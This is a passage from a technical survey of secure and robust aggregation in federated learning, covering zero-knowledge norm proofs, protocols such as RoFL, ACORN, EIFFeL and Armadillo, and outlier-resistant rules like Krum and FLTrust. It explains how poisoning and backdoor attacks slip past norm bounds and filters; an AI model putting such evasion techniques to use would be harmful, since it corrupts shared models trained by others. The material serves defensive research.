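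$$\langle w_a, w_b \rangle = B^2 + \chi t_1 + \chi^2 t_2.$$

Multiplying out the left-hand side gives $\langle v, v \rangle + \chi t_1 + \chi^2 t_2$. If $\langle v, v \rangle$ is not $B^2$, the two sides have only a negligible probability of agreeing for a challenge the client couldn't predict. The server also uses the commitments to check that the client computed $w_a$ and $w_b$ from the committed vectors. It learns nothing about $v$ from $w_a$ and $w_b$, because the random vectors hide it.

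In practice the client derives the challenge by hashing its own commitments, so it can send the whole proof in one message. It also replaces the long vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$ with an argument from the Bulletproofs proof system. The argument's length grows only with the logarithm of the vectors' length.

All this arithmetic is modular, so a large entry can have a small square. Modulo 101, for example, $45^2 = 2{,}025 \equiv 5$. An attacker with an entry of 45 could pass a test for a limit of 10, since $5 + 9^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 = 100$. The client must therefore also prove that no entry is large enough to wrap around. In *Armadillo*, the client multiplies its vector by 128 random patterns of 0, 1 and −1, and reveals the results behind random masks of limited size. If any entry is far too large, each result exceeds its permitted range with probability at least one half, so the client passes all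 128 tests with probability at most $2^{-128}$. For a vector of 65,536 entries, this rules out only values about 900,000 times as large as the honest limit, but that is enough because the modulus has 253 bits.

Proving an L∞ bound takes longer than proving an L2 bound because it needs a similar proof for every entry of the update. On one thread of a laptop-class chip, with about 16,000 parameters, Ma and colleagues measured 5.8 seconds for the L∞ proof and 2.1 seconds for the L2 proof.

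### Tying the proof to the masked sum

A client could prove that one update is short and then send the server another. In *RoFL* (2021), Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues prevent this by making the commitment itself the masked update. For each parameter, a client with the value $w$ and the total mask $r$ sends the pair

$$\big(g^{w} h^{r},\; g^{r}\big).$$

When the server multiplies the first parts from all clients, it gets $g^{\sum w} h^{\sum r}$. The recovery step of secure aggregation gives the server the total mask $\sum r$, which it uses to remove $h^{\sum r}$. It then searches for the exponent $\sum w$, which is feasible because the total is a fairly small number. The second parts let the server check that the total mask it recovered is the one the clients used. Ordinary secure aggregation has no such check, so a client that masks its update with one key and shares another can make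 the whole sum meaningless.

The overhead comes from sending a commitment for every parameter. For 262,000 parameters and an L∞ bound, each client uploads 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as the plain update, and takes 154 seconds to produce the proof on a fast machine. The server needs about 19 seconds to check each client.

To save time, Lycklama and colleagues let the server check a random selection of entries, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. Checking about 3,700 entries cuts the client's time to 9 seconds and, if at least 0.5 per cent of the entries break the limit, has only a one in 100 million chance of missing the violation. But a client that breaks the limit in one entry out of 262,000 would escape detection about 98.6 per cent of the time. Lycklama and colleagues consider an attack through so few parameters far-fetched. But Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023),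 discussing another system with random checks in *ACORN*, object that an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount. Random checking also doesn't work for L2 bounds, because a single unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

In ACORN, each client commits to its whole update at once and proves that it added the committed mask to the committed update. For 1,000 clients and 262,144 parameters, Bell and colleagues put each client's traffic at 1,032 kilobytes, compared with 1,030 for the same kind of secure aggregation without validation. Validation mainly adds computing time, and a client on a standard laptop needs up to 80 seconds for 250,000 parameters.

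### When a client cheats

In ACORN-detect, one of ACORN's two versions, the server can detect that the masks don't match the clients' commitments, but it can't repair the total, so it aborts the round. This keeps a corrupted sum out of the model, but it also lets a malicious client make a round fail by sabotaging its masks. Suppose 1 per cent of all clients are malicious and the server picks 1,000 at random. The chance that it picks no malicious client is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000, so training practically stops if every malicious client sabotages its masks. Even with one malicious client in a thousand, nearly two rounds in three would fail.

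RoFL has a similar weakness. The server discards a client whose norm proof fails and marks it as corrupt, but if the masks are inconsistent, the server abandons the round and tries again with other clients.

Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, go further by requiring a protocol to remove the malformed updates and still deliver the sum of the rest, including the updates of all honest clients. Each client splits its update and proof into secret shares, instead of masking the update, and distributes them among all the other clients, who check the proof together under the server's supervision. Some of these checkers may lie, but any $m+1$ honest ones hold enough shares to verify the proof, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients. The server uses an error-correcting code to recover the right answer from the redundant replies. By the code's standard condition, this works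 when $3m$ plus the number of dropouts is less than the total number of clients. The clients then add up only the shares of the valid updates and send the server the result.

EIFFeL can enforce any rule that a circuit of additions and multiplications can express, not only limits on norms. In its best-known test, with 100 clients, 10 of them poisoning, it trained a model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to the same accuracy as training without poisoning, and each iteration took 2.4 seconds. The test showed in 2021 that such a protocol could run, but EIFFeL doesn't scale, because every client handles shares of every other client's whole update, and each client's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues cite 94 megabytes per client for 100 clients and 10,000 parameters, and extrapolate to 240 gigabytes for 1,000 clients and 262,144 parameters.

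The task is easier with two servers, which can use the additive shares described in the previous section. ELSA, a 2023 system by Rathee and colleagues, splits each update between two servers, which then validate it jointly. The servers hold each client's shares separately, so they can leave out a client that fails and add up the others. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some designs of this kind run faster than single-server protocols. The obstacle is still keeping the servers separate. Lycklama and colleagues report that companies they had spoken to struggled to do this even with help from an outside non-profit.

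ACORN-robust gets the same result with one server. Two clients that share a mask, called neighbours, must both commit to it, and their commitments must match. If they don't, the server can identify the cheater as long as the other client is honest. Two malicious neighbours could cover for each other, so clients must commit to shares of their masks before they know who their neighbours are. The server then removes cheaters over further rounds. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of clients.

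### Armadillo's two layers

*Armadillo* (2025) removes cheaters without this series of rounds. It uses two layers of encryption, so that the long updates need only simple arithmetic and the more delicate work concerns short keys. In the outer layer, client $i$ encrypts its update $x_i$ as

$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + \Delta x_i \pmod q.$$

Here $A$ is a public random matrix with one row per parameter, $s_i$ is the client's secret key, $e_i$ is a small random error and $\Delta$ is a fixed scaling factor. The key has 256 entries regardless of the update's length. The scheme is secure because $A s_i + e_i$ looks random to anyone without the key, assuming that a standard problem called learning with errors is hard to solve.

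The server adds the encrypted updates, which gives an encryption of the total under the sum of the keys. Take the inputs 5, 7 and 9 again, with $q = 1{,}000$, $\Delta = 10$ and, for simplicity, a single number $A = 37$. If the keys are 12, 20 and 5 and the errors are 1, −1 and 2, the clients send

$$\begin{aligned}
37 \cdot 12 + 1 + 50 &= 495\\
37 \cdot 20 - 1 + 70 &= 809\\
37 \cdot 5 + 2 + 90 &= 277
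\end{aligned}$$

The total is 1,581, which is 581 modulo 1,000. The keys add up to 37, and 37 × 37 = 1,369, which is 369 modulo 1,000. Subtracting 369 from 581 gives 212. The server rounds this to the nearest multiple of 10, which is 210, and divides by 10 to get 21.

In the inner layer, the server needs only the sum of the clients' keys to decrypt. Each client secret-shares its key among a committee of other clients, 512 in the standard configuration. The members add the shares they receive, as in DisAgg, and the server reconstructs the summed key from their totals. If a client drops out before sending its encrypted update, the server can leave it out, because no other client's message contains a mask that depends on it.

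Each client proves that it formed $y_i$ correctly, that its update is within the L2 and L∞ bounds, and that its error is small. Without the last proof, the third client in the example could choose an error of 400 and raise the decrypted total by 40 while still stating an input of 9. All these statements concern sums and products, which take little computation to prove. In protocols with pairwise masks, the client would have to prove that it ran a pseudorandom generator correctly, which takes much more computation.

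The client also proves that the shares it committed to lie on one polynomial that contains its key, but it can still encrypt a wrong share for one member of the committee. If a malicious client sends a good share to member 1 and a bad one to member 2, only member 1 includes the client in its total, and the two totals no longer belong to the same polynomial. Member 2 therefore complains to the server. To stop malicious members from accusing honest clients, the complaint must contain the decrypted share and a proof that the decryption is correct, and the server compares the share with the client's commitment. The server then tells all members which clients to leave out. If a few malicious members still send false totals, error correction removes their effect.

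An aggregation takes three rounds, and only the first involves all the clients. Ma and colleagues calculate that ACORN-robust, with 1,000 clients, finishes at least 90 per cent of the time within 9 rounds when 1 per cent of the clients are corrupt, 11 rounds when 5 per cent are, and 13 rounds when 10 per cent are.

Adding rounds to a protocol also makes each round slower, because fewer clients can drop out per round and the server has to wait longer for slow phones. If a protocol can tolerate 10 per cent dropouts in total, a version with three rounds can lose 3.3 per cent in each, while one with eleven can lose only 0.9 per cent. In a simulated network, the server waited 12 seconds per round for Armadillo and between 22.5 and 25.5 seconds for ACORN-robust. A complete sum took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. Nobody had implemented ACORN-robust,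 so Ma and colleagues estimated its computing time by counting operations. Armadillo's clients do about 1.6 times as much computing as ACORN-robust's.

### What Armadillo guarantees

Ma and colleagues define two properties. Let $Z$ be a set of inputs, and let $m$ clients be malicious. A protocol has robustness if, whatever those clients do, an honest server always ends up with a value of the form

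$$\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} x_i \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j, \qquad z_j \in Z,$$

where the first sum covers the honest clients that have not dropped out and $Z$ contains every possible input. This rules out a ruined round, but a client can still submit −59. Disruption resistance is the same condition with $Z$ restricted to valid inputs, here the vectors within the norm bounds.

The second definition still lets the malicious clients choose any $z_j$ in $Z$. If all 50 of them agree to submit the most harmful update that the bounds allow, the protocol includes those updates in the sum and still satisfies the definition.

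The guarantees also depend on the server and the committee. Privacy holds against a curious server that colludes with a limited share of the clients, provided it follows the protocol. A malicious server could pair an honest client's encrypted share with a false commitment, causing an honest committee member to complain and reveal the share. The standard settings assume that at most 5 per cent of clients are corrupt and at most 5 per cent drop out. With a committee of 512, the inner layer can withstand up to 75 corrupt members and up to 30 dropouts among the others. At the assumed rates, a random committee fails to meet these conditions with a probability below $2^{-52}$. The timing comparison goes beyond these settings, to 10 per cent dropouts and up to 10 per cent corruption, for which the committee would need 832 members.

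Ma and colleagues argue that nobody has proved RoFL and ACORN-detect private against a malicious server, although both papers claim this. The usual proof replaces some of the masks after the server has shown which clients it counts as online, which is impossible once those clients have committed to their masks. This gap in the proof doesn't imply an attack. Ma and colleagues also found that ACORN-detect as published can abort if honest clients drop out at certain points in the protocol, and they fixed this by adding a round.

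| System | Rule it can enforce | Whom it trusts | If a client cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | L2 or L∞ bound | Server follows the protocol, for a correct result; privacy claim against a malicious server is disputed | Discards clients with a failed norm proof; aborts if masks are inconsistent |
| EIFFeL | Any rule written as an arithmetic circuit | Server for correctness but not for privacy; more than two thirds of clients | Delivers the sum of valid inputs |
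| ELSA | Joint validation of shared inputs | Two servers that do not collude | Servers can leave out the invalid input |
| ACORN-detect | L2 or L∞ bound | As RoFL | Aborts |
| ACORN-robust | L2 or L∞ bound | Server follows the protocol | Delivers the sum of valid inputs, in 9 to 13 rounds with 1,000 clients |
| Armadillo | L2 and L∞ bounds | Server follows the protocol; most of the committee | Delivers the sum of valid inputs, in 3 rounds |

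Model size limits all the single-server systems. Ma and colleagues tested updates of up to about 16,000 parameters and say large language models are out of scope. The largest network Lycklama and colleagues trained with RoFL had 818,000 parameters.

### Backdoors that fit inside the bound

How much protection a norm bound gives depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with two image classifiers. One learned handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, of whom 30 took part in each round. The other learned to recognise objects in photographs from 100 clients, 40 per round. In each classifier they planted one backdoor on common inputs and one on rare inputs. The backdoors on common inputs made the digit classifier read sevens as ones and, as in the test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, made the object classifier label green cars as birds. The rare inputs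 were European-style sevens and aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines livery, which did not appear in the original photographs.

Without a bound, one client could again plant the common backdoors by model replacement in a single round. L2 bounds of 4 for digits and 5 for photographs prevented this. They also stopped three adaptive attacks. One kept the update within the limit throughout training, another changed mainly parameters that honest clients rarely touch, and a third simulated the coming rounds to find an update that would last. A bound also stopped a single-round attack on rare inputs.

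Without a bound, one malicious client taking part in every round kept the common backdoors above 95 per cent accuracy for digits and 80 per cent for photographs. L2 bounds of 1 for digits and 5 for photographs prevented this with hardly any loss of accuracy on the main task. Bounds of 10 for digits and 30 for photographs were too loose, while bounds of 0.1 and 1 were so tight that they slowed honest training.

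Honest updates also shrink as training proceeds, so a fixed bound becomes looser. Lycklama and colleagues recommend setting the bound at 1.5 times the median length of the current updates. Clients report the lengths themselves, but a minority of liars can't move the median far. With this rule, the common digit backdoor almost never succeeded when up to 6.6 per cent of the selected clients were malicious, but its success rate passed 50 per cent when 26.7 per cent were.

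With one malicious client taking part in every round, the rare backdoors reached 50 per cent accuracy after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for photographs, while the common backdoors stayed below 10 per cent throughout. This fits the simple model above. Honest clients have many ordinary sevens and quickly correct the model on those, but they have few examples that would correct it on a European seven. An attacker can also turn a common input into a rare one by adding a small pattern of pixels. In a test, this raised backdoor accuracy by more than 85 percentage points for digits and 25 for photographs.

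Lycklama and colleagues argue that such attacks are hard to sustain in practice. The server picks clients at random from a large pool, so an attacker would have to control more than 1 per cent of the pool to be present round after round. In the largest deployments, that means hundreds of thousands of devices. The argument is reasonable for real phones but weaker if the attacker can register fake ones. It doesn't apply to ten hospitals that all take part in every round, because one compromised member has a tenth of the weight.

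Such an attacker doesn't need to craft its updates. For the rare backdoors, a client that followed the training procedure on mislabelled images achieved at least half the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning. Its update is of ordinary size, so it can truthfully prove that the norm is within the bound. To exclude this client with a norm bound alone, the server would have to set the limit so low that the model could no longer learn from honest clients with unusual data.

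## Outlier-resistant averaging of hidden updates

With robust aggregation, the server compares updates with one another, or with a reference it trusts, and limits the influence of outliers. This can reduce the weight of a malicious update whose direction is unusual but whose length is ordinary enough to pass a norm bound, which checks each update separately.

### The rules

Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for the same parameter. The mean is 54/5 = 10.8. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the last client had sent 50 million. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $f = 1$ it is (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3, or about 1.03.

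For whole updates, the server applies either rule to each parameter separately. If $\Delta_{(1),j} \le \dots \le \Delta_{(n),j}$ are the sorted values for parameter $j$, and $n$ is odd, then

$$\text{median}_j = \Delta_{((n+1)/2),\,j}, \qquad \text{trimmed mean}_j = \frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} \Delta_{(i),\,j}.$$

Treating the parameters separately can lose information. If three honest clients send (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), their mean is (1, 1, 1), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and the model learns nothing from any of them. The geometric median avoids this by treating each update as a point in space and finding the place with the smallest total distance to all of them,

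$$\arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \Delta_i - z \rVert.$$

In this example it is (1, 1, 1). For a single parameter it is the same as the ordinary median.

Krum selects one client's whole update. Each update gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server expects:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2.$$

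With the five numbers above and $f = 1$, $N_i$ contains two neighbours. The clients that sent 1.0 each score 0.01, those that sent 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the one that sent 50 scores about 4,792. Krum selects one of the 1.0 updates and discards the other updates. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

All these rules need most of the clients to be honest. FLTrust relies instead on a small clean dataset that the server has collected itself, known as the root dataset. The server trains on it to get a reference update $g_0$ and gives each client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero. It then rescales every update to the length of the reference and takes a weighted average:

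$$T_i = \max\!\left(0, \frac{\langle \Delta_i, g_0 \rangle}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert g_0 \rVert}\right), \qquad g = \frac{\sum_i T_i \, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

If the reference is (3, 4), which has length 5, a client that sends (6, 8) points in the same direction, so it scores 1 and the server shortens its update to (3, 4). A client that sends (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.6. An attacker that sends (−30, −40) scores 0, so its update has no effect, however long it is. The weighted average is ((3, 4) + 0.6 × (5, 0))/1.6 = (3.75, 2.5). In *ByzSFL*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) credit FLTrust with withstanding more than 90 per cent malicious clients, since attackers can't change the reference, however many there are.

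### Why a sum is not enough

Five clients that all send 10.8 produce the same total, 54, as the five clients above, but their median is 10.8 instead of 1.0. A server that sees only the total therefore can't compute the median. It also can't run Krum, which uses the distance between every pair of updates, or FLTrust, which uses one cosine per client.

A general protocol for computing on hidden values can do all this, but comparisons are slow. An ordinary program compares two numbers from the first digit and stops where they differ. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) points out that a hidden computation must work through every digit, because the stopping point would reveal something about the numbers. For the same reason, a sorting procedure has to make a fixed sequence of comparisons, whatever the data. Batcher's sorting network,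 a standard construction, needs 3,839 comparisons to sort 256 values. Sorting that many values for each of a million model parameters takes 3.8 billion comparisons in every round.

The server could also find the median by repeated halving. It uses secure aggregation to count the clients whose values are below the midpoint of the range, then repeats this in the half that contains the median. With 16-bit values this takes 16 rounds, and a client can lie in each one. *RFLPA* gives the same logarithmic number of rounds for existing secure methods based on ranking, and leaves ranking-based rules to future work.

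The geometric median needs only sums. Starting from a guess $z$, the server repeatedly computes

$$z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \Delta_i / \lVert \Delta_i - z \rVert}{\sum_i 1 / \lVert \Delta_i - z \rVert}.$$

Each client can compute its own distance from $z$ and submit its weighted update and its weight through secure aggregation. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui proposed a method of this kind for federated learning. The method needs several secure sums per round, and the server has to accept the weights as reported. A client at distance 49 should give itself a weight of 1/49, but the masking protocol does not prevent it from claiming a weight of 1.

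### Distances and angles from secret shares

Clients that hold Shamir shares can multiply them as well as add them. Suppose a client hides the value 3 on the line $3 + 2x$, and the server's reference value, 4, is on the line $4 + x$. The clients at points 1, 2 and 3 hold 5, 7 and 9 from the first line and 5, 6 and 7 from the second. They multiply their two shares and get 25, 42 and 63. These numbers lie on the parabola

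$$(3 + 2x)(4 + x) = 12 + 11x + 2x^2,$$

whose value at zero is 3 × 4. Three points determine a parabola, so the server can find this value, as 3 × 25 − 3 × 42 + 63 = 12. In an example this small it could also factor the parabola and recover both inputs. The clients can prevent this by sharing out the products afresh before anyone reveals a result. For whole updates, they add up the products over all parameters, which gives an inner product. To get a squared distance, they subtract one client's shares from another's and square the differences.

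BREA, which So, Güler and Avestimehr published in 2020, uses such distances to run a Krum-type rule. Every client sends shares of its update to every other client, and the clients compute a share of the distance between each pair of updates. The server reconstructs the distances and chooses which updates to keep, and the clients add up their shares of the chosen updates. The server never sees an update, but it learns the distance between every pair. In a group of hospitals, these distances may show which ones have similar patients.

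BREA's main drawback is traffic, because each client sends every other client a message as long as its whole update. With 1.6 million parameters at four bytes each and 1,000 clients, each client sends 6.4 gigabytes per round. Mai and colleagues also object that BREA assumes phones can contact one another directly.

RFLPA (2024) uses FLTrust's rule, so it computes one similarity per client instead of a distance for every pair of clients. It also packs many parameters into each polynomial, which makes the shares shorter but creates a new leak. Suppose the update is (2, −1, 4, 5, 6, 3), the reference is (1, 2, 0, 3, −2, 1) and each polynomial holds two values. The straightforward method gives the server three partial products, 0, 15 and −9, when it needs only their total, 6. Since the server knows the reference, it can learn something about two particular parameters from each partial product.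 In RFLPA, the clients therefore secret-share their partial results again and add them up in hidden form, so the server learns only the total.

For the network with 1.6 million parameters, each client's traffic stayed at about 82.5 megabytes however many clients took part, roughly 13 times the size of a plain update at four bytes per parameter. With 2,000 clients, traffic per client was 99.3 per cent lower than with BREA. Packing also lowers the number of colluders the system can tolerate. In the timing tests, the polynomials had degree 0.4$n$ and held 0.1$n$ values each. With 1,000 clients, up to 301 can then pool their shares without learning anything, compared with 400 if each polynomial held one value.

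According to the security proof, all the server learns about the clients' inputs is the trust scores and the combined update. But the server chooses the reference, and if it picks one with a single non-zero entry, the similarity it recovers is that entry of the client's rescaled update. In some models, that entry shows whether the client typed a particular word. Clients receive the reference and could refuse such an odd one, but the server could still use a less obvious reference to measure a client's update along a direction that interests it.

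Mai and colleagues tested two attacks. In one, malicious clients sent random noise with a standard deviation of 200, and in the other they trained on swapped labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 30 per cent of the clients malicious, the models reached these accuracies:

| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76% | 13% | 59% |
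| Trimmed mean | 76% | 47% | 56% |
| Bulyan (selection followed by trimming) | 77% | 27% | 40% |
| BREA | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| RFLPA | 74% | 69% | 69% |

These attacks are crude. Noise of that size would also fail a norm check, and neither attack takes the trust score into account.

### Splitting the work between servers

Fan and colleagues have each client calculate its own FLTrust score and prove the result, which removes the weakness of self-reported weights. One server holds the root dataset and the decryption key, and sends the reference to the clients. Each client multiplies its rescaled update by its score, then encrypts both the score and the weighted update with the Paillier scheme, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. It attaches a short zero-knowledge proof that it followed the formula. A second server, which has no key, checks the proofs,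 leaves out clients that fail and adds up the rest. The first server decrypts the two totals, divides the total weighted update by the total score and publishes the new model.

Neither server sees an individual update or score, so ByzSFL leaks less than RFLPA. Its privacy depends on the two servers not colluding, since one has the key and the other has the encrypted updates. Checking a proof takes the same small amount of computation for any size of model, but producing one takes the client a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues claim an overall speed-up of about 100 times over existing solutions. The method suits FLTrust because a client can compute its score from its own update and a public reference. Fan and colleagues say that their software also supports Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, but they do not explain how a client would compute these without seeing the other clients'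 updates.

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) handles those rules with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows both addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers. Two or more servers hold pieces of the key, and all of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. Comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the servers multiply everything by a secret random positive number $r$, decrypt the results and compare those. Multiplying by a positive number does not change the order. With $r = 7$, the difference between 1.1 and 1.0 appears as 0.7 and that between 50 and 1.0 as 343, so the servers can see which value is larger without seeing the values themselves.

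They do see the proportions, however, since the second gap is 490 times the first whatever $r$ is. If a server also colludes with two clients that sent 1.0 and 1.1, it can calculate $r$ = 0.7/0.1 = 7 and work out everyone else's value. To guard against such collusion, Kasyap and colleagues add a small random amount to every disguised result. This amount must be less than half of $r$ times the smallest gap that matters, to preserve the order. A client that knows a gap 100 times as large can therefore still estimate $r$ to within half a per cent, and so estimate the other updates well.

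The commitments are a more serious problem. Each client publishes $g^{u}$ for every parameter $u$ so that the servers can check one another, but leaves out the random factor that hides the value in a Pedersen commitment. A parameter rounded to 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, and $g$ is public, so anyone can find the parameter by trying them all. Kasyap and colleagues rely on the difficulty of recovering an exponent, but recovery is difficult only when the exponent comes from a very large range.

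Their measurements give a good idea of how the rules differ in cost. With two servers and 100,000 parameters, the communication in gigabytes was:

| Clients | Norm limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

FLTrust's overhead grows in proportion to the number of clients because it compares each update with the reference once. Krum compares all pairs of updates, so doubling the clients should quadruple the overhead, as it does between 50 and 100 clients. The last Krum figure is about half of what this growth rate would give, and the paper does not explain why. The trimmed mean's overhead grows at a rate between these two because Kasyap and colleagues sort with Batcher's network.

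### Comparing the sums of small groups

A server can also keep ordinary secure aggregation and divide the clients into groups. It obtains one sum per group and applies the median or another robust rule to the sums. SAFELearning, for example, assigns groups at random, so attackers can't choose whether to share a group or spread out. This approach needs no new cryptography, and each client may even do less work, since it shares masks with fewer others.

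The size of the groups determines both privacy and robustness. Small groups expose their members more to attacks on the sum, such as that of Shrikanth and colleagues. Larger groups, though, are more likely to contain an attacker, and one attacker is enough to spoil a group's sum. If a fraction $p$ of the clients is malicious and a group has $s$ members, the chance that the group is clean is about $(1-p)^s$. The median needs more than half of the groups to be clean, which requires

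$$s < \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

If 1 per cent of clients are malicious, groups can have up to 68 members. The limit falls to 13 at 5 per cent and 6 at 10 per cent. These limits are averages, so a careful operator would choose smaller groups. If the server rejects a group, it also loses the honest updates in it.

### A filter that outsiders can check

In most of these systems, clients have to trust whoever runs the filter to apply it correctly. A dishonest server could reject a competitor's updates by calling them outliers. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a protocol in which the aggregator, the server that combines the updates, has to prove that it scored, filtered and averaged them by the published rule. The aggregator can read every update, but other clients and outside auditors cannot. The protocol suits a group of hospitals that trust a coordinator to keep their updates confidential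 but not to treat them fairly.

Each client scales its update to length 1. It then publishes a Pedersen commitment to each parameter of the scaled update, and one to the original length, on a public record that nobody can delete from. It sends the aggregator the values and the random numbers that open the commitments. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates $u_i$ to get a reference $\bar u$ and accepts each update whose cosine with the reference is at least a published threshold $T$. It restores the accepted updates to their original lengths and averages them.

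A cosine involves a square root and a division, both awkward to prove. Since $u_i$ has length 1, the aggregator can prove two simpler conditions instead:

$$\langle \bar u, u_i \rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar u, u_i \rangle^2 \ge T^2\, \lVert \bar u \rVert^2.$$

Suppose six honest clients send (1, 0) and four malicious ones send (0, 1). The reference is (6, 4), with squared length 52. With $T = 0.7$, the right-hand side is 0.49 × 52 = 25.48. The squared inner product with the reference is 6² = 36 for each honest update, which is above this limit, and 4² = 16 for each malicious one, which is below it.

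For each client, the aggregator commits to a 1 if the update passed and to a 0 if it failed, and proves that the hidden digit is correct without showing which it is. It then multiplies each update by its digit, so that rejected updates drop out of the sum. The sum of the digits is the hidden number $m$ of accepted clients. For each parameter with total $S$, the aggregator publishes a rounded average $z$ and proves that

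$$-m \le 2(mz - S) \le m.$$

If three accepted values add up to 100, the correct average, rounded to the nearest whole number, is 33, and 2 × (3 × 33 − 100) = −2 lies between −3 and 3. If the aggregator claimed 35, it would get 2 × (3 × 35 − 100) = 10, which is outside that range, so it could not complete the proof.

Anyone checking the proofs also checks that they cover every signed submission on the record, so the aggregator can't leave a client out without being detected. The proofs don't reveal which clients were rejected or how many, so attackers get no feedback they could use to find the threshold unless they collude with the aggregator. The guarantee assumes that each client can submit only once, so the system still needs a way to keep out fake clients.

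The rule has weaknesses that a proof of correct execution cannot remove. In the example, the threshold of 0.903 that Lesaignoux and colleagues used in their timing tests would make the right-hand side 42.4, and all ten clients would fail. An optional extension sets the threshold at the average cosine, here about 0.72, which separates the two groups. The cosine also ignores length, and the published protocol sets no upper limit on the original lengths. A client whose update points in nearly the right direction but is a thousand times too long could therefore pass the filter and dominate the average. A norm-bound proof would prevent this and should add little overhead, since it would concern only one committed number per client.

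Lesaignoux and colleagues implemented the proofs in Python and report that at the scales they tested, the aggregator could produce them, and others check them, within minutes. The proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger systems they estimated the time from the number of operations:

| Parameters | Clients | Producing the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
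| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

These estimates leave out the proofs that clients scaled their updates properly. Without those proofs, a client and the aggregator could collude to submit an update of the wrong form. Checking the proofs would take another 28 minutes in the largest case. With 1,000 clients submitting a million parameters each, every round also adds a billion commitments, or roughly 30 gigabytes, to the public record.

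### How the rules fare against attacks made for them

Attackers who know that the server looks for outliers can try to send updates that don't stand out. In the LIE attack, named after *A Little Is Enough*, malicious clients train honestly, compute the mean and standard deviation of their own updates for each parameter, and send the mean plus a small multiple of the standard deviation. If honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, two attackers might send 1.15. No value looks suspicious, but the median moves from 1.0 to 1.05, and the same happens to the other parameters in every round. In the Min-max and Min-sum attacks, malicious clients look for the most harmful update whose distances from other updates still seem normal. STATOPT pushes every parameter in the opposite direction from where training would move it. In Mimic, all the attackers copy one honest client, so its data counts many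 times over.

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested these five attacks and label swapping on three tasks with 10 to 40 per cent malicious clients. The tasks were recognising handwritten characters (with 30 clients according to the main text and 50 according to the appendix), classifying artificial data and judging the sentiment of tweets. They compared their filter with the median, with Krum and with four detectors that inspect every update in readable form. Krum had the advantage of knowing the true number of attackers. Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the loss of accuracy compared with plain averaging without an attack was:

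| Defence | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FLAegis (detector) | 1.8 |
| The provable cosine filter | 2.7 |
| Median | 2.8 |
| Krum | 4.1 |
| Lomar (detector) | 10.4 |
| M3D-FL (detector) | 19.5 |
| SafeFL (detector) | 21.9 |

FLAegis, an earlier filter by some of the same researchers, uses operations that are impractical to prove. Restricting the filter to provable steps increased the average loss by less than one percentage point. The other three detectors did well against some attacks and failed completely against others, even though they could read every update. With 40 per cent of the clients running STATOPT, Lomar's accuracy fell to 22 per cent on the five-class artificial data and 51 per cent on the two-class tweets, about the same as guessing. SafeFL reached only 7 to 15 per cent on handwriting under LIE, Mimic and Min-max.

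The plain median did surprisingly well. It differed from the provable filter by 0.15 points, far less than the variation in the results, and lost less accuracy on two of the three tasks. Neither the median nor Krum collapsed in the results Lesaignoux and colleagues report, although they write that every baseline which beat their method on one attack collapsed on another. Their filter did worst under STATOPT, where its accuracy on tweets fell to 75 per cent with 40 per cent attackers, while the median and Krum stayed near 79.

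On handwriting, the filter reportedly classified every client correctly under Mimic, which is hard to explain. If the attackers send an exact copy of an honest client's update, the copies and the original have the same cosine, so the filter must accept or reject them together and should have misclassified at least one client.

None of the six attacks was designed specifically against this filter, although LIE, Min-max and Min-sum target outlier detection in general. An attacker who knew the threshold could do better, because an update with a cosine of 0.903 to the reference can still put 43 per cent of its length into any direction perpendicular to it ($\sqrt{1 - 0.903^2} \approx 0.43$). If enough clients colluded to do this, they would also pull the reference towards themselves.

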